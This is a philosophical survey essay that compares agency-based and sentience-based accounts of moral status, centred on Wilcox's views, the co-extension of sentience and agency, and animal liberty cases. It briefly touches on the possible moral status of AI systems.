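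This is a serious challenge to anyone who defends Vulcans by pointing to their goals, but a narrow sentientist such as Smithies can accept all of it and conclude that neither Vulcan has moral status. Smithies would also deny that the zombie has real beliefs, because he thinks beliefs must be able to play a rational role and only states suitably related to consciousness can. Shepherd replies that people seem to make rational inferences and adjust their plans unconsciously. That is good evidence that some rational processes in conscious people are unconscious, but, as with the distracted driver, it does not by itself show that there could be a mind in which all of them are.

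### Respect without welfare

Even if nothing is good or bad for an unfeeling agent, it might still be wrong to coerce it. In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen develops this idea using a distinction from Warren Quinn. Some of our obligations to people aim at their welfare. Others come from their authority to run their own lives, and we owe these even to people who run their lives badly. Mogensen argues that a being could be owed only the second kind, just as many animals are probably owed only the first.

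Mogensen imagines a being called Artemis, who may be an alien or a robot. She can reflect on what to do, and her judgements about what is worthwhile are reasonably accurate and guide her behaviour. She knows enough about the world to choose sensibly, and nobody has manipulated her into having her values. Mogensen thinks this is enough to make her autonomous, and the description does not include any emotions.

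Mogensen argues that Artemis could be motivated without affect. He thinks Radioman lacks something that would make sense of his behaviour, and that either affect or a judgement about value could do this. Artemis has such a judgement. If Mogensen is right, an agent could also have real reasons without the pleasant feelings that Wilcox expects.

But Mogensen doesn't think Artemis has a welfare, because in his view what is good for people can't leave them completely cold. Suppose Stan, a successful city lawyer, sincerely believes that he would be better off in a small town near his family. Yet whenever he visits, he is glum and can hardly get out of bed. Mogensen thinks Stan is wrong about what is good for him, because small-town life doesn't resonate with him. Nothing resonates with Artemis, so nothing is good for her. Mogensen holds that her autonomy can still give her moral status.

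This avoids the main problem for Delon, because it doesn't require that anything be good or bad for an agent that feels nothing. But it conflicts with a premise Wilcox shares with most sentientists, that a being without morally significant interests has no moral status. Sentientists will ask how people can owe Artemis respect for her own sake if nothing can make her life better or worse. A referee has authority over a match, but the players mainly owe it to one another to obey her. Mogensen has to show that people owe it to Artemis herself, and not just to others, to respect her authority over her life.

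The case of Artemis gives little support to the view that agency in Wilcox's sense is enough for moral status, because she has autonomy in the strong sense, which Jane lost and dogs never had. A dog that felt nothing would have no claim to this kind of respect. Mogensen also leaves open the possibility that autonomy requires phenomenal consciousness, in which case Artemis would be conscious, much like a Vulcan.

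In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) make a political argument of a similar kind. John Rawls held that people count as full and equal members of society because they have two "moral powers", the ability to understand and act on principles of justice and the ability to form and pursue their own view of a good life. He meant this as a political idea of the person, which people could accept without agreeing about the nature of the mind. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, so a non-sentient AI system could in principle be a person and share our moral status. They don't think that current systems have these powers or that later ones will develop them by accident. Someone would probably have to design a system to have them in a stable, lasting form.

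They expect the objection that suffering matters more than any abstract idea of personhood. They reply that treating people as *merely* sentient would leave out most of what we owe them, as it would for AI systems that were persons. They don't infer that artificial persons should have exactly the rights that humans have. Such persons might differ greatly from humans in what they need to continue existing and in why they cooperate, so the obligations would have to differ too.

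The reply is convincing about what we owe to persons, but less so about whether a being with no feelings matters at all. A sentientist can agree that personhood adds to what we owe someone who already matters. Rawls's reasons for keeping theories of the mind out of politics also may not carry over to ethics. A state might sensibly decline to take sides on whether its citizens need to be sentient, but a philosopher who asks whether switching off a machine would wrong it can hardly avoid the question of sentience.

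### The sentientist's reply

Brouwer and van der Deijl question what Kagan means by agency. If beliefs and desires are just states that help to produce behaviour, a thermostat seems to have both. As Daniel Dennett argued, it has a simple goal, set by its owner, and a sensor that detects when the goal is unmet. Moss similarly grows away from the sun towards the damp, dark places where it does well. Kagan doesn't think plants matter, and says they don't care what happens to them. But Brouwer and van der Deijl think that caring, in any sense that matters ethically, has to be an experience. So Kagan must either count thermostats as agents or use a notion of caring that excludes his robots.

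Kagan told them that one could require more complicated representations and more flexible behaviour, which HAL has and thermostats lack. They doubt there is any principled level of complexity at which moral status begins. Leonard Dung's work on artificial agency makes Kagan's suggestion more precise by treating agency as a profile with several dimensions, including how far a system pursues goals, how well it plans ahead and whether it acts for reasons. A thermostat scores near zero on most of these, so its differences from HAL are real. But they are mostly differences of degree, and we can't use them to determine where something starts to be at stake for the system.

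Sentience may have unclear boundaries too, so vagueness alone is a weak objection. Sentientists have a better objection, that extra complexity seems irrelevant unless it changes what an agent's goals mean to it. Shepherd reports that DeGrazia applies this even to conscious angels who want to do what is right but have no feelings about it. DeGrazia thinks they have nothing at stake if they don't care emotionally whether they succeed.

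Brouwer and van der Deijl take a weaker position than DeGrazia. They think that an experience of longing could matter even if it was neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and they use "sentience" for consciousness in general. Their reply therefore gives a reason to deny moral status to unconscious robots but not to Vulcans. Shepherd's question about why the longing has to be conscious also applies to their view. They answer that without experience, longing does not differ in kind from the behaviour of a thermostat, but a defender of unconscious emotion would deny this.

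Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini have argued that artificial language agents (programs that use a language model to plan and act) could have well-being without phenomenal consciousness. Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, replies that their arguments fail to show this and that their view has consequences even more counterintuitive than those they object to in sentientism. Corporations are an obvious worry for any such view, because if having goals and acting on them were enough for well-being, a large company might have it.

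Kammerer raises a different challenge to sentientists, who are confident that consciousness matters because it seems obviously important from the inside. He argues that if materialism is true, introspection gives us a misleading picture of consciousness, so we should not trust what it suggests about value. Dung, in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, argues that materialists can reject this reasoning and still believe that sentience matters. A natural reply is that we could be wrong about what a pain is and still be right that it is bad.

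Kammerer's argument, if it succeeds, would remove a reason for thinking that only conscious beings matter, but someone would still need to explain why goals matter without consciousness. Our confidence that frustrated goals are bad may well come from how frustration feels. If it does, his argument would weaken that confidence too.

### Escaping the disguise objection

These views give moral status to possible beings that sentience accounts exclude, so they are not sentience accounts under another name. Delon holds that all sentient beings and all agents matter, whether or not the two groups overlap. Mogensen counts Artemis among the beings that have a welfare. The views might still include all the same actual beings as sentientism. Delon leaves open whether the mere possibility of unfeeling agents would be enough to show that moral status doesn't fundamentally depend on sentience.

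Defenders of agency accounts have to show instead that an unfeeling agent can be wronged for its own sake. Delon would have to explain why frustrating an aim is bad for an agent that will never mind. Mogensen doesn't need that claim but has to explain why an agent's authority deserves respect if the agent has no welfare. All of them need to separate the agents that matter from thermostats without relying on feelings. The suggestion that the robots matter because of their emotions shows how difficult this is. It grants moral status to beings that no sentientist would include, but a critic could say that it keeps everything sentientists care about except consciousness.

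Wilcox could join them by returning to the view in his thesis, which allowed for agents without sentience. He would then face most of the same questions, and his position would be harder to defend in one respect. Because he makes agency the sole basis of moral status, he cannot say, as Delon can, that an animal unable to act at all still matters because it suffers.

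## Can two accounts that cover the same beings give different reasons?

If the Co-Extension Thesis is true, no being could have moral status on the agency account and lack it on the sentience account. A critic may conclude that the two accounts are the same.

### Hearts, kidneys and triangles

The philosopher W. V. Quine used the example of creatures with hearts and creatures with kidneys. Philosophers assume, for the sake of the example, that every creature with a heart has kidneys and vice versa. The two descriptions are then co-extensive, meaning they are true of exactly the same creatures. But having a heart is still a different property from having kidneys, and a vet could not save a cat with kidney failure by treating its heart.

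Having a heart and having kidneys also explain different things. A cat's blood circulates because the cat has a heart. Its kidneys don't explain the circulation, even if every animal with circulating blood has kidneys. Two people could therefore agree about which animals have circulating blood and disagree about why it circulates.

So covering the same beings does not by itself make two accounts the same. But Quine's example is easier than Wilcox's case, because a creature with a heart and no kidneys could exist even if none ever has, and this possibility helps to show that the two properties differ. Wilcox can't point to a possible agent without feelings, because he thinks none could exist.

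Triangles are a closer comparison. A closed figure with straight sides has three sides if and only if it has three angles, and nobody could draw an exception, but having three sides is a different property from having three angles. A carpenter making a triangular frame needs three lengths of wood because the frame has three sides, and she has three joints to glue because it has three corners. She would still order the right amount of wood and glue if she swapped these explanations, but her reasons would be wrong.

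Some philosophers hold that properties are the same if they belong to the same things in every possible situation, so "three-sided" and "three-angled" describe one property. If they are right, and if the Co-Extension Thesis is necessarily true, then agency and sentience are also one property. Wilcox could not then say that moral status comes from agency and *not* from sentience.

But this view of properties has odd results elsewhere. It implies that being a round square is the same property as being the largest prime number, because nothing could be either. Its defenders also need to make sense of the carpenter's two explanations. They might say that an explanation depends on how we describe a thing as well as which property it has. Wilcox could then restate his claim as the view that describing a dog as an agent, but not describing it as sentient, explains why it matters.

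### Which feature does the explaining

Philosophers say that one fact grounds another if the second holds because of the first, in a non-causal sense of "because". For example, the set whose only member is Socrates necessarily exists if and only if Socrates exists. But the set exists because Socrates does, and not the other way around.

The best-known question of this kind comes from Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. The question is still a good one even if the gods necessarily love all and only pious acts. If the gods love the acts because the acts are pious, their love is excellent evidence of piety, but something else makes the acts pious.

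A dog might matter morally because it feels, with its agency merely accompanying the feeling, or because it is an agent that also happens to feel. Or both capacities might come from something more basic, and the dog might matter because of that. Similarly, a triangle's number of sides and number of angles both seem to follow from its shape, and neither obviously explains the other.

So a critic cannot infer that two accounts are the same because they cover the same beings, even if they necessarily do. But this doesn't favor Wilcox's explanation over the sentientist's. For example, "because it has a heart" and "because it has kidneys" are different explanations of why a cat's blood circulates, and the second is wrong.

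### Moral theories with identical verdicts

Ethicists have had a similar dispute about whole moral theories. Consequentialists think that whether an act is right depends on how its outcome compares with those of the alternatives. Many of their opponents think it can be wrong to break a promise even if breaking it would do slightly more good. But Dreier's *In Defense of Consequentializing* argues that every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist equivalent that agrees with it about every act.

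To consequentialize an opposing theory, a philosopher takes whatever is relevant about an act on that theory and counts it as part of the outcome. If breaking promises is wrong, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. Ranking the outcomes takes some care. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, by Douglas Portmore, Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Most people think he should keep his promise, although two broken promises seem worse than one. Consequentializers therefore rank the outcomes from Abe's own position. He has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should prefer the outcome in which he keeps his.

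Portmore also thinks such counterparts are available for all plausible theories. Hurley (2022) disagrees in *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?*, arguing that a consequentialist counterpart of Kantian ethics either leaves out something Kantians consider relevant or is no longer a substantive form of consequentialism.

If the copies succeed, Dreier thinks that each is the original theory in another notation, much as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. Someone pressing the disguise objection needs a principle like this. But theories can agree in their verdicts and still disagree about what makes acts right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which acts are right because they accord with God's will, and God, being perfectly good, wants us to produce as much pleasure as possible. A utilitarian could permit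 the same acts but think they are right because of their outcomes. It is hard to believe that these are one theory in two notations, since an atheist could accept the second but not the first.

The agency and sentience accounts are more like this pair than like the two temperature scales. Replacing sentience with agency changes which feature of the dog is supposed to explain why it matters, whereas converting Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves the measured quantity the same. In *Going Algorithmic*, Baumann similarly holds that a moral theory should identify the right acts and explain what makes them right. He thinks that when two theories identify the same acts but explain them in incompatible ways, the verdicts do not determine which theory is correct.

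This result is mixed for Wilcox because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the technique works for other theories too. Someone who thinks that acts are right because they respect humanity can match a utilitarian's verdicts by assuming that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximises pleasure. The Co-Extension Thesis has the same form as this assumption. If covering the right beings were enough to support the agency account, a sentientist could use the thesis just as easily to support the sentience account. Wilcox argues for the thesis using theories of pleasure and desire, rather than simply stipulating it. But showing that two capacities always occur together doesn't show which of them explains moral status.

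An account can also lose some of its appeal by matching another. Muñoz (2020) argues in *The Rejection of Consequentializing* that this happens to consequentialism. In his view, the theory is compelling because it treats actions in terms of their outcomes, which leaves no deep difference between killing and letting die. Consequentialists can match common opinion by saying that killing makes an outcome worse, but doing so undermines what made their theory compelling.

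Agency accounts may have a similar problem. To many people, agency seems important because agents can reflect on their lives and govern themselves. Wilcox lowers the requirement for agency until every animal in pain meets it, and a Kantian may feel that he has removed what made agency important. He can reply with the case of Jane, whose main interests seem to survive the loss of her ability to reflect. This reply is fair, but it shows only that these interests don't depend on reflection, which leaves open whether they depend on agency.

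### How strong the connection is

Co-extension can be accidental, as it would be if exactly the same people in a village owned boats and pianos. It can also result from a law of nature. In Newton's physics, everything that resists a push also attracts other things by gravity, but a universe with different laws might contain something that did only one of these. The connection between having three sides and having three angles is stronger still, because it would hold under any laws of nature.

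In his thesis, Wilcox treated only the step from sentience to agency as logically necessary, and by 2020 he treated both directions that way.

| Connection between sentience and agency | Could an agent lack feelings? | Could a being with feelings lack agency? |
|---|---|---|
| An accident | Yes | Yes |
| A law of nature | Only under different laws | Only under different laws |
| Wilcox's view in 2017 | Only under different laws | No |
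| Wilcox's view in 2020 | No | No |

The more closely agency and sentience are connected, the fewer cases could show which one matters. If everyone invited to a dinner happens to own both a boat and a piano, one guest could sell her piano and see whether she is still invited. If the connection is a law of nature, we can still imagine a world with different laws. On the view in the thesis, we could imagine an agent with no feelings and ask whether it would be wrong to kill it. On the 2020 view, such an agent is as impossible as a four-sided triangle, so we cannot use it to test which capacity matters.

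This rules out some evidence for both sides. Wilcox can't use Kagan's robots or Chalmers's Vulcans to support the agency account, however strongly people sympathise with them, because he has to say that no agent could be as Kagan and Chalmers describe. Likewise, a sentientist who accepts the Co-Extension Thesis can't appeal to a creature that suffers but can't act.

Perhaps we could still ask whether an unfeeling agent would matter if there could be one, but we would have only our intuitions to go on, and it is unclear why they should be reliable about something that could not exist. People do reason sensibly about impossible things. Mathematicians, for example, suppose that there is a largest prime number in order to prove that there isn't, but they can use rules of proof to work out what follows.

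A more promising test is to vary how much of each capacity a being has. Two capacities can vary independently even if no being has one without the other, just as doubling the lengths of a triangle's sides leaves its angles unchanged. Two animals might both feel and act, but one might have much stronger feelings or be able to do much more. We could then ask whether their claims on us vary with their feelings or with their agency. Chalmers uses a test of this kind when he compares ordinary people with people whose pleasures and pains are all very faint.

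However, the results would be hard to apply to Wilcox's account, because he holds that the strength of a being's interests can vary but its moral status cannot. A sentientist can hold this too. If people with faint feelings have claims as strong as anyone else's, this suggests that the strength of their interests does not depend on how intense their feelings are, but they might still need some feelings to have moral status.

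### The argument without any mention of experience

If the two accounts cover the same beings in every possible case, we have to compare the arguments for them. Wilcox claims that his argument from final desires does not depend on sentience. But in the 2020 paper, he says that oil doesn't matter to a car because cars have no subjective experience. We can test his claim by removing this explanation and seeing whether the argument still excludes cars and daffodils.

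Wilcox comes close to doing this himself in one chapter of the thesis. He says there that a being with no desires or preferences would be indifferent to how others treated it and that nothing they did would affect it. "Affect" must have a special meaning here, because frost affects a daffodil and rust affects a car. He presumably means that neither makes a difference that matters *to* the daffodil or the car. If we explain mattering in terms of desire, the argument becomes:

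1. A being has morally significant interests only if it wants something for its own sake.
2. To want something is to be in a state that represents it and, together with suitable belief-like states, moves the being to get it.
3. A being with such desires and belief-like states can act on motivating reasons, so it is an agent.
4. So only agents have morally significant interests.

None of these steps mentions experience, and the second fits Wilcox's own description of desires.

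The rewritten argument does exclude an ordinary daffodil, which needs sunlight but has no representation of sunlight that combines with anything like a belief to make it act. It also excludes an ordinary car. A dashboard warning light may indicate that the oil is low, but this does not cause the car to get more.

People who think plants matter will reject the first premise. The thesis discusses Gary Varner, who argues that an organism's biological functions give it interests. Varner points out that a person can have an interest in drinking water without wanting any, so interests need not come from desires. He says plants differ from cars because natural selection gave plants their functions.

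Wilcox answers by asking why it is good for people to fulfil their biological functions. Good nutrition, for example, prevents suffering and keeps people alive to enjoy other goods, most of which involve experience. A plant has no experiences, so nutrition can't be good for it in these ways. Reproduction doesn't benefit a plant either, because parents seem to benefit from having children through their experiences and through raising the children. Saying that a plant flourishes doesn't show that anything is good for it, because people flourish when they successfully pursue things that are good for them, and Wilcox thinks a plant has no such goods to pursue.

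This reply excludes plants because they lack *experience*, before the question of agency comes up. But we can also rewrite the reply in terms of what a being wants. Good nutrition and staying alive help people do and get what they want. Raising children is good for many parents because they want a relationship with their children. A plant wants nothing, so growing or reproducing can't help it in this way. The new version is about as convincing as the original.

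In the same chapter, Wilcox criticises Joel Feinberg for basing interests on desires and beliefs. He considers this too strict and complains that Feinberg gives little argument for it. Yet the rewritten argument needs a weaker version of Feinberg's view, on which a being must have some desire before anything can be good for it, but need not desire everything that is good for it.

A modified car is a harder test. Suppose a mechanic gives the car a map of the town and a device that drives it to a garage whenever its oil is low. If one road is blocked, the car uses the map to find another. The car now has a state that represents having enough oil and moves it to get some, guided by something like a belief about where the garage is. If the device has no further goal, the car seems to want oil for its own sake, as the second premise defines wanting. The rewritten argument doesn't exclude the car,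 and Wilcox's argument that agency is sufficient for moral status would then imply that the car matters.

Wilcox surely doesn't want that result. He could require more complicated desires, but we could then make the car more complicated. He could exclude the car immediately by saying that it has no experience, but the rewritten argument was supposed to avoid appealing to experience.

### The consciousness requirement

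In the thesis, Wilcox says that agency in the relevant sense requires phenomenal consciousness. He also thinks that only a self can have desires and beliefs and use them to start an action, and that without an "I" that acts, there is only behaviour. On this view, even the modified car is not an agent.

This requirement does not make agency depend on sentience as Wilcox defines it, since Vulcans are conscious but not sentient. Narrow sentientists therefore can't say that he has secretly relied on the feelings they consider essential. Broad sentientists have a better objection, because consciousness distinguishes a dog from the modified car.

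Wilcox could reply that consciousness is a precondition of agency and not the reason agents matter. Suppose a man owes a shop ten pounds because he agreed to pay it. He could not have agreed in his sleep, but he doesn't owe the money *because* he was awake. In the same way, a being might have to be conscious to want things and act, but matter because it wants things and acts. The Blob supports this reply to some extent, since it is conscious but indifferent to everything, and many people doubt that it matters.

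We can know that a being needs both consciousness and desires to matter without knowing which of them explains why it matters. A critic might answer that consciousness must be part of the reason, since making the modified car conscious would turn it into something we could wrong. But being awake can make the same kind of difference to whether someone owes money. If the man mumbles "I'll pay" in his sleep, he owes nothing, whereas if he says it when awake, he may owe ten pounds, and we still think he owes it because he agreed.

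Wilcox's reason for thinking that an agent must be conscious is therefore important. His reason may be that nothing could matter to a being without experience. He says something very like this early in the thesis, where he concludes that subjective consciousness is necessary for having interests. If that is his reason, consciousness already helps explain why beings have interests, and his argument is not independent of broad sentientism.

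Another possible reason is that an unconscious thing cannot really act. The requirement would then come from the nature of agency, and the argument would remain independent. But this is hard to reconcile with his willingness to count any state that functions like a desire as part of a motivating reason. He would also have to explain why the difference between acting and merely behaving matters so much morally. If he answered that nothing is at stake for a thing that merely behaves, because it experiences nothing, he would be giving the first reason again.

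If one accepts Wilcox's view of desire, the argument from final desires can probably do without pleasure and pain, but it is much less clear that it can do without consciousness.

### Whether desire is the real ground

Even if Wilcox's argument doesn't depend on sentience, it may support a desire account rather than an agency account. It has the same form as the argument he rejects as sentientism in disguise, but with final desires in place of sentience. If agency merely accompanies the important feature in the rejected argument, it seems to merely accompany final desires in his.

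In the thesis, Wilcox also says that hurting and killing are wrong because they frustrate the victim's desires, and one can state both explanations without mentioning the victim's ability to act. Since he wants the basis of moral status to explain such wrongs, this also suggests that the basis is desire.

The same goes for his claim that agency is what rival views have in common. On his own theory, sentience and agency both require final desires, which suggests that the common element is desire. Perry's redundancy argument, which concerns whether one capacity already explains the value of another, also seems to favour desire over the ability to act on it.

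Wilcox's best reply is that desire is part of agency. A state is a desire for water, and not just a mental picture of water, because it would move its owner to get water in suitable circumstances. Similarly, a carved piece of wood is a bishop only because of how players may move it in chess. Someone who said that a player lost because of her bishop, and not because of anything to do with chess, would seem to have misunderstood what a bishop is. Wilcox could likewise say that someone who bases moral status on final desires is already basing it on a central part of agency.

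A sentientist might make the same reply: if an experience is pleasant because its subject wants it, then final desires are also part of sentience. But Wilcox thinks a desire need not involve any feeling, and in the thesis he argues that real desires always motivate. On his view, explaining what a desire is requires mentioning motivation but not pleasure, which gives him a reason to associate desire more closely with agency than with sentience. Smithies would reject this reason because he explains desire in terms of pleasure.

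The reply is also incomplete, because a creature can be motivated without being able to act. The swimmer that thrashes about when it is cold may want to be warm but not know how to achieve this. If it matters morally, this seems to be because it wants something, even though it cannot yet act for a reason. Wilcox could say that its motivation is enough for moral status. That would also let him include creatures that suffer and want their pain to end but can't do anything about it. However, he would have to give up his claim that moral status requires the capacity for intentional action.

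Wilcox has another reply, which does not depend on a theory of desire. In the 2020 paper, he suggests that making their own choices can be valuable for agents even if they don't want a choice or see having one as valuable. If interfering with such an agent wrongs it without frustrating any of its desires, a pure desire account leaves something out. The section *Do the two accounts require different treatment?* discusses whether there is a duty not to interfere in such cases. Even if there is, a critic could say that beings matter because of their desires and that agency only adds to what we owe them. That would resemble Thomas's view, with desire in place of sentience and self-awareness.

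The worry about desire is a serious problem for the claim that agency is the sole basis of moral status, but it is different from the original objection that agency accounts are sentience accounts in disguise. If desires need not involve feelings, an account based on them is not a sentience account. Critics who press this worry would have to drop the charge that Wilcox is a sentientist and argue instead that he has misidentified the basis of his own account.

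## Do the two accounts require different treatment?

Wilcox thinks the two accounts differ on what people may do to a being for its own good. On his account, overriding an agent's choice wrongs the agent to some extent even if the agent ends up better off, although weightier considerations can justify the interference. He says sentientists usually object to interference only when it leaves the being worse off. If he is right, two people could agree about which animals matter and still disagree about whether to keep a cat indoors for its own good.

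### The cat at the door

Suppose a cat wants to go out, and her owner knows how her life will go either way. Her welfare will be 8 if he keeps her in and 6 if he lets her roam, because roaming will leave her cold and she will lose a few fights. Nobody can measure a cat's welfare this precisely, but the numbers make the views easier to compare.

Hedonist sentientists think only feelings make a life go better or worse, so if the numbers measure the cat's feelings, they will want the owner to keep the door shut.

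A desire-based sentientist asks instead how well the cat's desires are satisfied. The cat wants to go out, and if she wants it badly enough, she might score 5 indoors and 7 outdoors. The sentientist would then let her out, as Wilcox would. But if the sofa, the food and the company satisfy so many of her other desires that she again scores 8 indoors and 6 outdoors, the sentientist would keep her in, while Wilcox would still let her out.

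Wilcox can accept these scores and still think that shutting the door wrongs the cat to some extent, because it takes away the cat's choice. But Wilcox gives no rule for weighing choice against welfare, so this doesn't settle what the owner should do. He should still keep the cat in if her choice counts for as much as one point of welfare, but let her out if it counts for three.

| View | Indoors | Outdoors | What the owner has reason to do |
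|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonist sentience account | 8 | 6 | Keep her in |
| Desire-based sentience account, strong desire to roam | 5 | 7 | Let her out |
| Desire-based sentience account, other desires outweigh roaming | 8 | 6 | Keep her in |
| Agency account | 8 | 6 | Keep her in for her welfare, but let her out because she chooses it |

In his thesis, Wilcox describes a dog that likes to eat grass on its walks and sometimes gets mild indigestion from it. If the enjoyment and the discomfort exactly cancel out, someone who cares only about the dog's welfare has no reason to let it eat the grass. Wilcox thinks the dog's choice is a reason to let it.

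The views also differ about changing what an animal wants. Suppose a drug would remove the cat's wish to roam and raise her indoor score to 9. A simple desire-based account would count this as an improvement. But Wilcox (2022) argues in *The Harm of Desire Modification in Non-Human Animals* that changing animals' desires can harm them by undermining their agency, at least in cases like brainwashing.

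### How much freedom an animal should have

Wilcox thinks an agent's freedom should depend on how well it can grasp the consequences of its choices. An adult who understands the risks of rock climbing may take it up, but a cat doesn't understand the risks of traffic. In the thesis, he says that agents without autonomy should never be free to do things that would seriously harm them, although people should protect them in the least restrictive way. If the house is next to a motorway, he and the sentientists will agree that the cat should stay indoors.

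He takes the Mental Capacity Act 2005 as his model. As he describes the Act, people who cannot make an important decision, such as whether to accept medical treatment, keep the right to make other choices, including poor ones. Others may take away their liberty only to keep them alive or prevent significant harm. Similarly, he thinks owners should offer a dog a choice of meals, feed it when it wants to eat and let it lead the walk, though they may still coax it towards what is good for it.

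So the disagreement is limited to choices that bring an animal no benefit, or leave it worse off but not seriously harmed. Wilcox doesn't say where serious harm begins. If a drop from 8 to 6 counts as serious harm, he would keep the cat indoors too.

The two accounts differ even less in practice because a real owner doesn't know the cat's scores, and the cat may well be the better judge of what she enjoys. A sentientist can therefore favour letting the cat choose without thinking that choice is good in itself. Schmidt (2015) argues in *Why Animals have an Interest in Freedom* that animal freedom should be an important goal even if it is valuable to animals only as a means to other things.

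### Sebo and the case of Jane

Most people accept a duty not to interfere with adult humans for their own good. Jeff Sebo offers a way to extend such duties to animals. In *Agency and Moral Status* (2017), he distinguishes perceptual agency from propositional agency, which involves thoughts that a sentence could express. He argues that many animals have perceptual agency and many humans have both, and that humans and animals have the same kind of moral status insofar as they exercise the same kind of agency. According to Wilcox, Sebo thinks that agents have rights to life, liberty and property, given certain assumptions about interests and rights. Wilcox's own list replaces property with freedom from pain.

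Wilcox relies on the case of Jane, who lost her autonomy but kept her agency. It would be wrong to lock her in a cellar, but a hedonist can explain why, since she would hate it there. A better test is a case where somebody moves her to a comfortable house and plans her days so well that she is slightly happier than she would have made herself. Wilcox would say that this still wrongs her, for the same kind of reason that it would have wronged her before she lost her autonomy. It wrongs her less than it would have then, because she can no longer make as many kinds of choice.

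Someone might reply that people should respect Jane's choices out of regard for the person she used to be. Wilcox anticipates this reply and argues separately that liberty matters for agents who have never been autonomous. Alasdair Cochrane disagrees.

### Cochrane's argument about liberty

Cochrane (2009), in *Do animals have an interest in liberty?*, argues that liberty is good for most animals only when it brings them something else, such as pleasure or relief from frustration, but he thinks it is good in itself for most humans. In *The Truman Show*, Truman is happy, but he doesn't know that his life is a television programme and his wife and friends are actors. Cochrane thinks he would be better off knowing the truth even if it made him less happy. He also thinks freedom would be in the interests of a slave whose upbringing has made her want only to serve her master, even though she already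 gets what she wants.

Wilcox agrees about humans. In the thesis, he imagines an adviser who always knows which way of spending your day off would satisfy you most. Many people would still want to choose for themselves. He also thinks someone should be free to buy the same disappointing lunch every day, even if they never learn from it.

Cochrane thinks liberty is valuable for humans because they are autonomous. Truman and the slave cannot form and pursue their own ideas of a good life, because other people have already decided what their lives will be. Most animals cannot form such ideas whether or not they are free. (Cochrane is unsure about great apes, whales and dolphins, and suggests people should perhaps err on the side of caution.) So he thinks breeding and training a human to be a gymnast would harm her even if her trainers were kind, but breeding and training a horse for show jumping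 need not harm it.

Regan suggested that animals have a simpler sort of autonomy, the ability to have preferences and act to satisfy them. This is close to agency in Wilcox's sense. Cochrane replies that a pet dog with a loving owner can exercise this ability without being free, by pursuing food, comfort and company. A slave with a kind master, by contrast, cannot choose her own way of life.

Some philosophers argue that animals should have liberty because natural behaviour is good for them. Cochrane and Wilcox both reject this argument. Stags and walruses naturally fight over mates, but a badly wounded loser doesn't seem better off for having fought.

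### Wilcox's reply to Cochrane

Cochrane's reply to Regan works for most pets, but it would not work for an animal that makes no choices. In *The Intrinsic Value of Liberty for Non-Human Animals*, Wilcox (2021) imagines a horse called Florence, whose devoted ranger plans every minute of her day, including when she eats, exercises and sees other horses. Wilcox stipulates that her life is very pleasant and satisfying, but unlike Cochrane's dog, she doesn't pursue any of her desires herself. She also never gets to form more particular desires, such as wanting to swim in a certain lake or spend time with a certain horse.

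Wilcox thinks this arrangement harms Florence, and he compares her with people who lack autonomy. James, who is severely autistic, enjoys playing Jenga but sometimes chooses to sit alone, although the game would satisfy him more. He has a strong desire to do as he is told, so his support worker gets him to play by telling him that he has to. Wilcox thinks the support worker acts wrongly even though James is better off.

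Most readers will probably agree, but perhaps not because choice is good in itself for James. The support worker manipulates him, and carers who get used to overriding people will often be mistaken about what is good for those people. Wilcox stipulates that this support worker is not mistaken, but when we react to the case, it is hard to set aside what usually happens.

Wilcox has a more direct argument about two people who spend their days watching television and seeing friends, with no plan for their lives. One could reflect and make a plan but never does, while the other lacks that ability. He argues that if the first person's unreflective choices determine the course of her life, then so do the second person's, and liberty is valuable to both for the same reason.

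Cochrane could answer that interfering with the first person takes away her chance to start reflecting, a chance the other never had. Wilcox objects that if only reflective choices count as self-determination, many ordinary people rarely determine their own lives. In the thesis, he compares agents without autonomy to medieval builders who supposedly built churches without an architect, deciding on each part as they reached it. The comparison suggests that a life can take shape without a plan. But Cochrane can accept that and still deny that a horse benefits from shaping her own life, apart from how it feels and what she gets from it.

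Browning and Veit complain in *Freedom and animal welfare* (2021) that debates about captive animals too often consist of people exchanging intuitions. That is a reasonable worry about Florence and James, but experiments might not settle the matter either. If horses became calmer when they could choose when to eat, Cochrane would say that choice was good for them because it made them calmer.

### Pain and death

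Both accounts imply that it is wrong to hurt or kill animals without good reason. They differ mainly about why. A sentientist will say that kicking a dog is wrong because it hurts the dog, whereas Wilcox will say that it is wrong because it frustrates one of the dog's desires.

Even if pain is unpleasant because it frustrates a desire for it to stop, a hedonist can still say that kicking a dog is wrong because it causes an unpleasant experience. The hedonist's case is even stronger if the dog wants the pain to stop because of how it feels.

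Wilcox's claim that causing pain *undermines agency* also seems odd. A sprained ankle can stop a keen skater from skating, but Wilcox treats that as a further harm. The pain would still be bad for someone who had planned to spend the day on the sofa. Frustrated desire may explain why hurting people is wrong, but their ability to act adds little to the explanation.

In Wilcox's view, death harms agents partly by depriving them of desires they would have formed and satisfied. A teenager who dies may never have thought about having children, but he has lost the chance to want and have them.

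Jeff McMahan argues that death harms an animal less if the animal has only weak psychological connections to its future self, such as memories and lasting desires. This makes no difference to the choice between sentience and agency accounts, because McMahan could discount the loss on either one. If someone painlessly kills a cow with two good years ahead of her, she loses two years of pleasure according to a hedonist, and two years of satisfied desires according to Wilcox.

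### Whether sentientists can accept the duty

The duty of non-interference is therefore the main practical difference between the accounts. But the sentientists Wilcox contrasts himself with are also welfarists, who judge acts morally by their effects on well-being. Neither view implies the other, because sentientism is about which beings matter and why, while welfarism is about what people owe them.

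An agency theorist could be a welfarist, who might think that the cat matters because she is an agent but that only the satisfaction of her desires counts. This theorist would keep the cat indoors when the scores are 8 and 6. A sentientist could also reject welfarism, and hold that the cat matters because she can feel but that people should respect her choices. The disagreement about the door is therefore about whether to accept welfarism, and does not show what gives the cat moral status.

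Thomas already holds something close to this. She thinks agency entitles animals to certain freedoms but is not the source of their moral status, and Wilcox himself says that one could call hers a sentience account. She is not a perfect example, because she counts these freedoms as part of an animal's well-being, whereas the duty in Wilcox's 2020 paper is supposed to hold whatever the effect on well-being.

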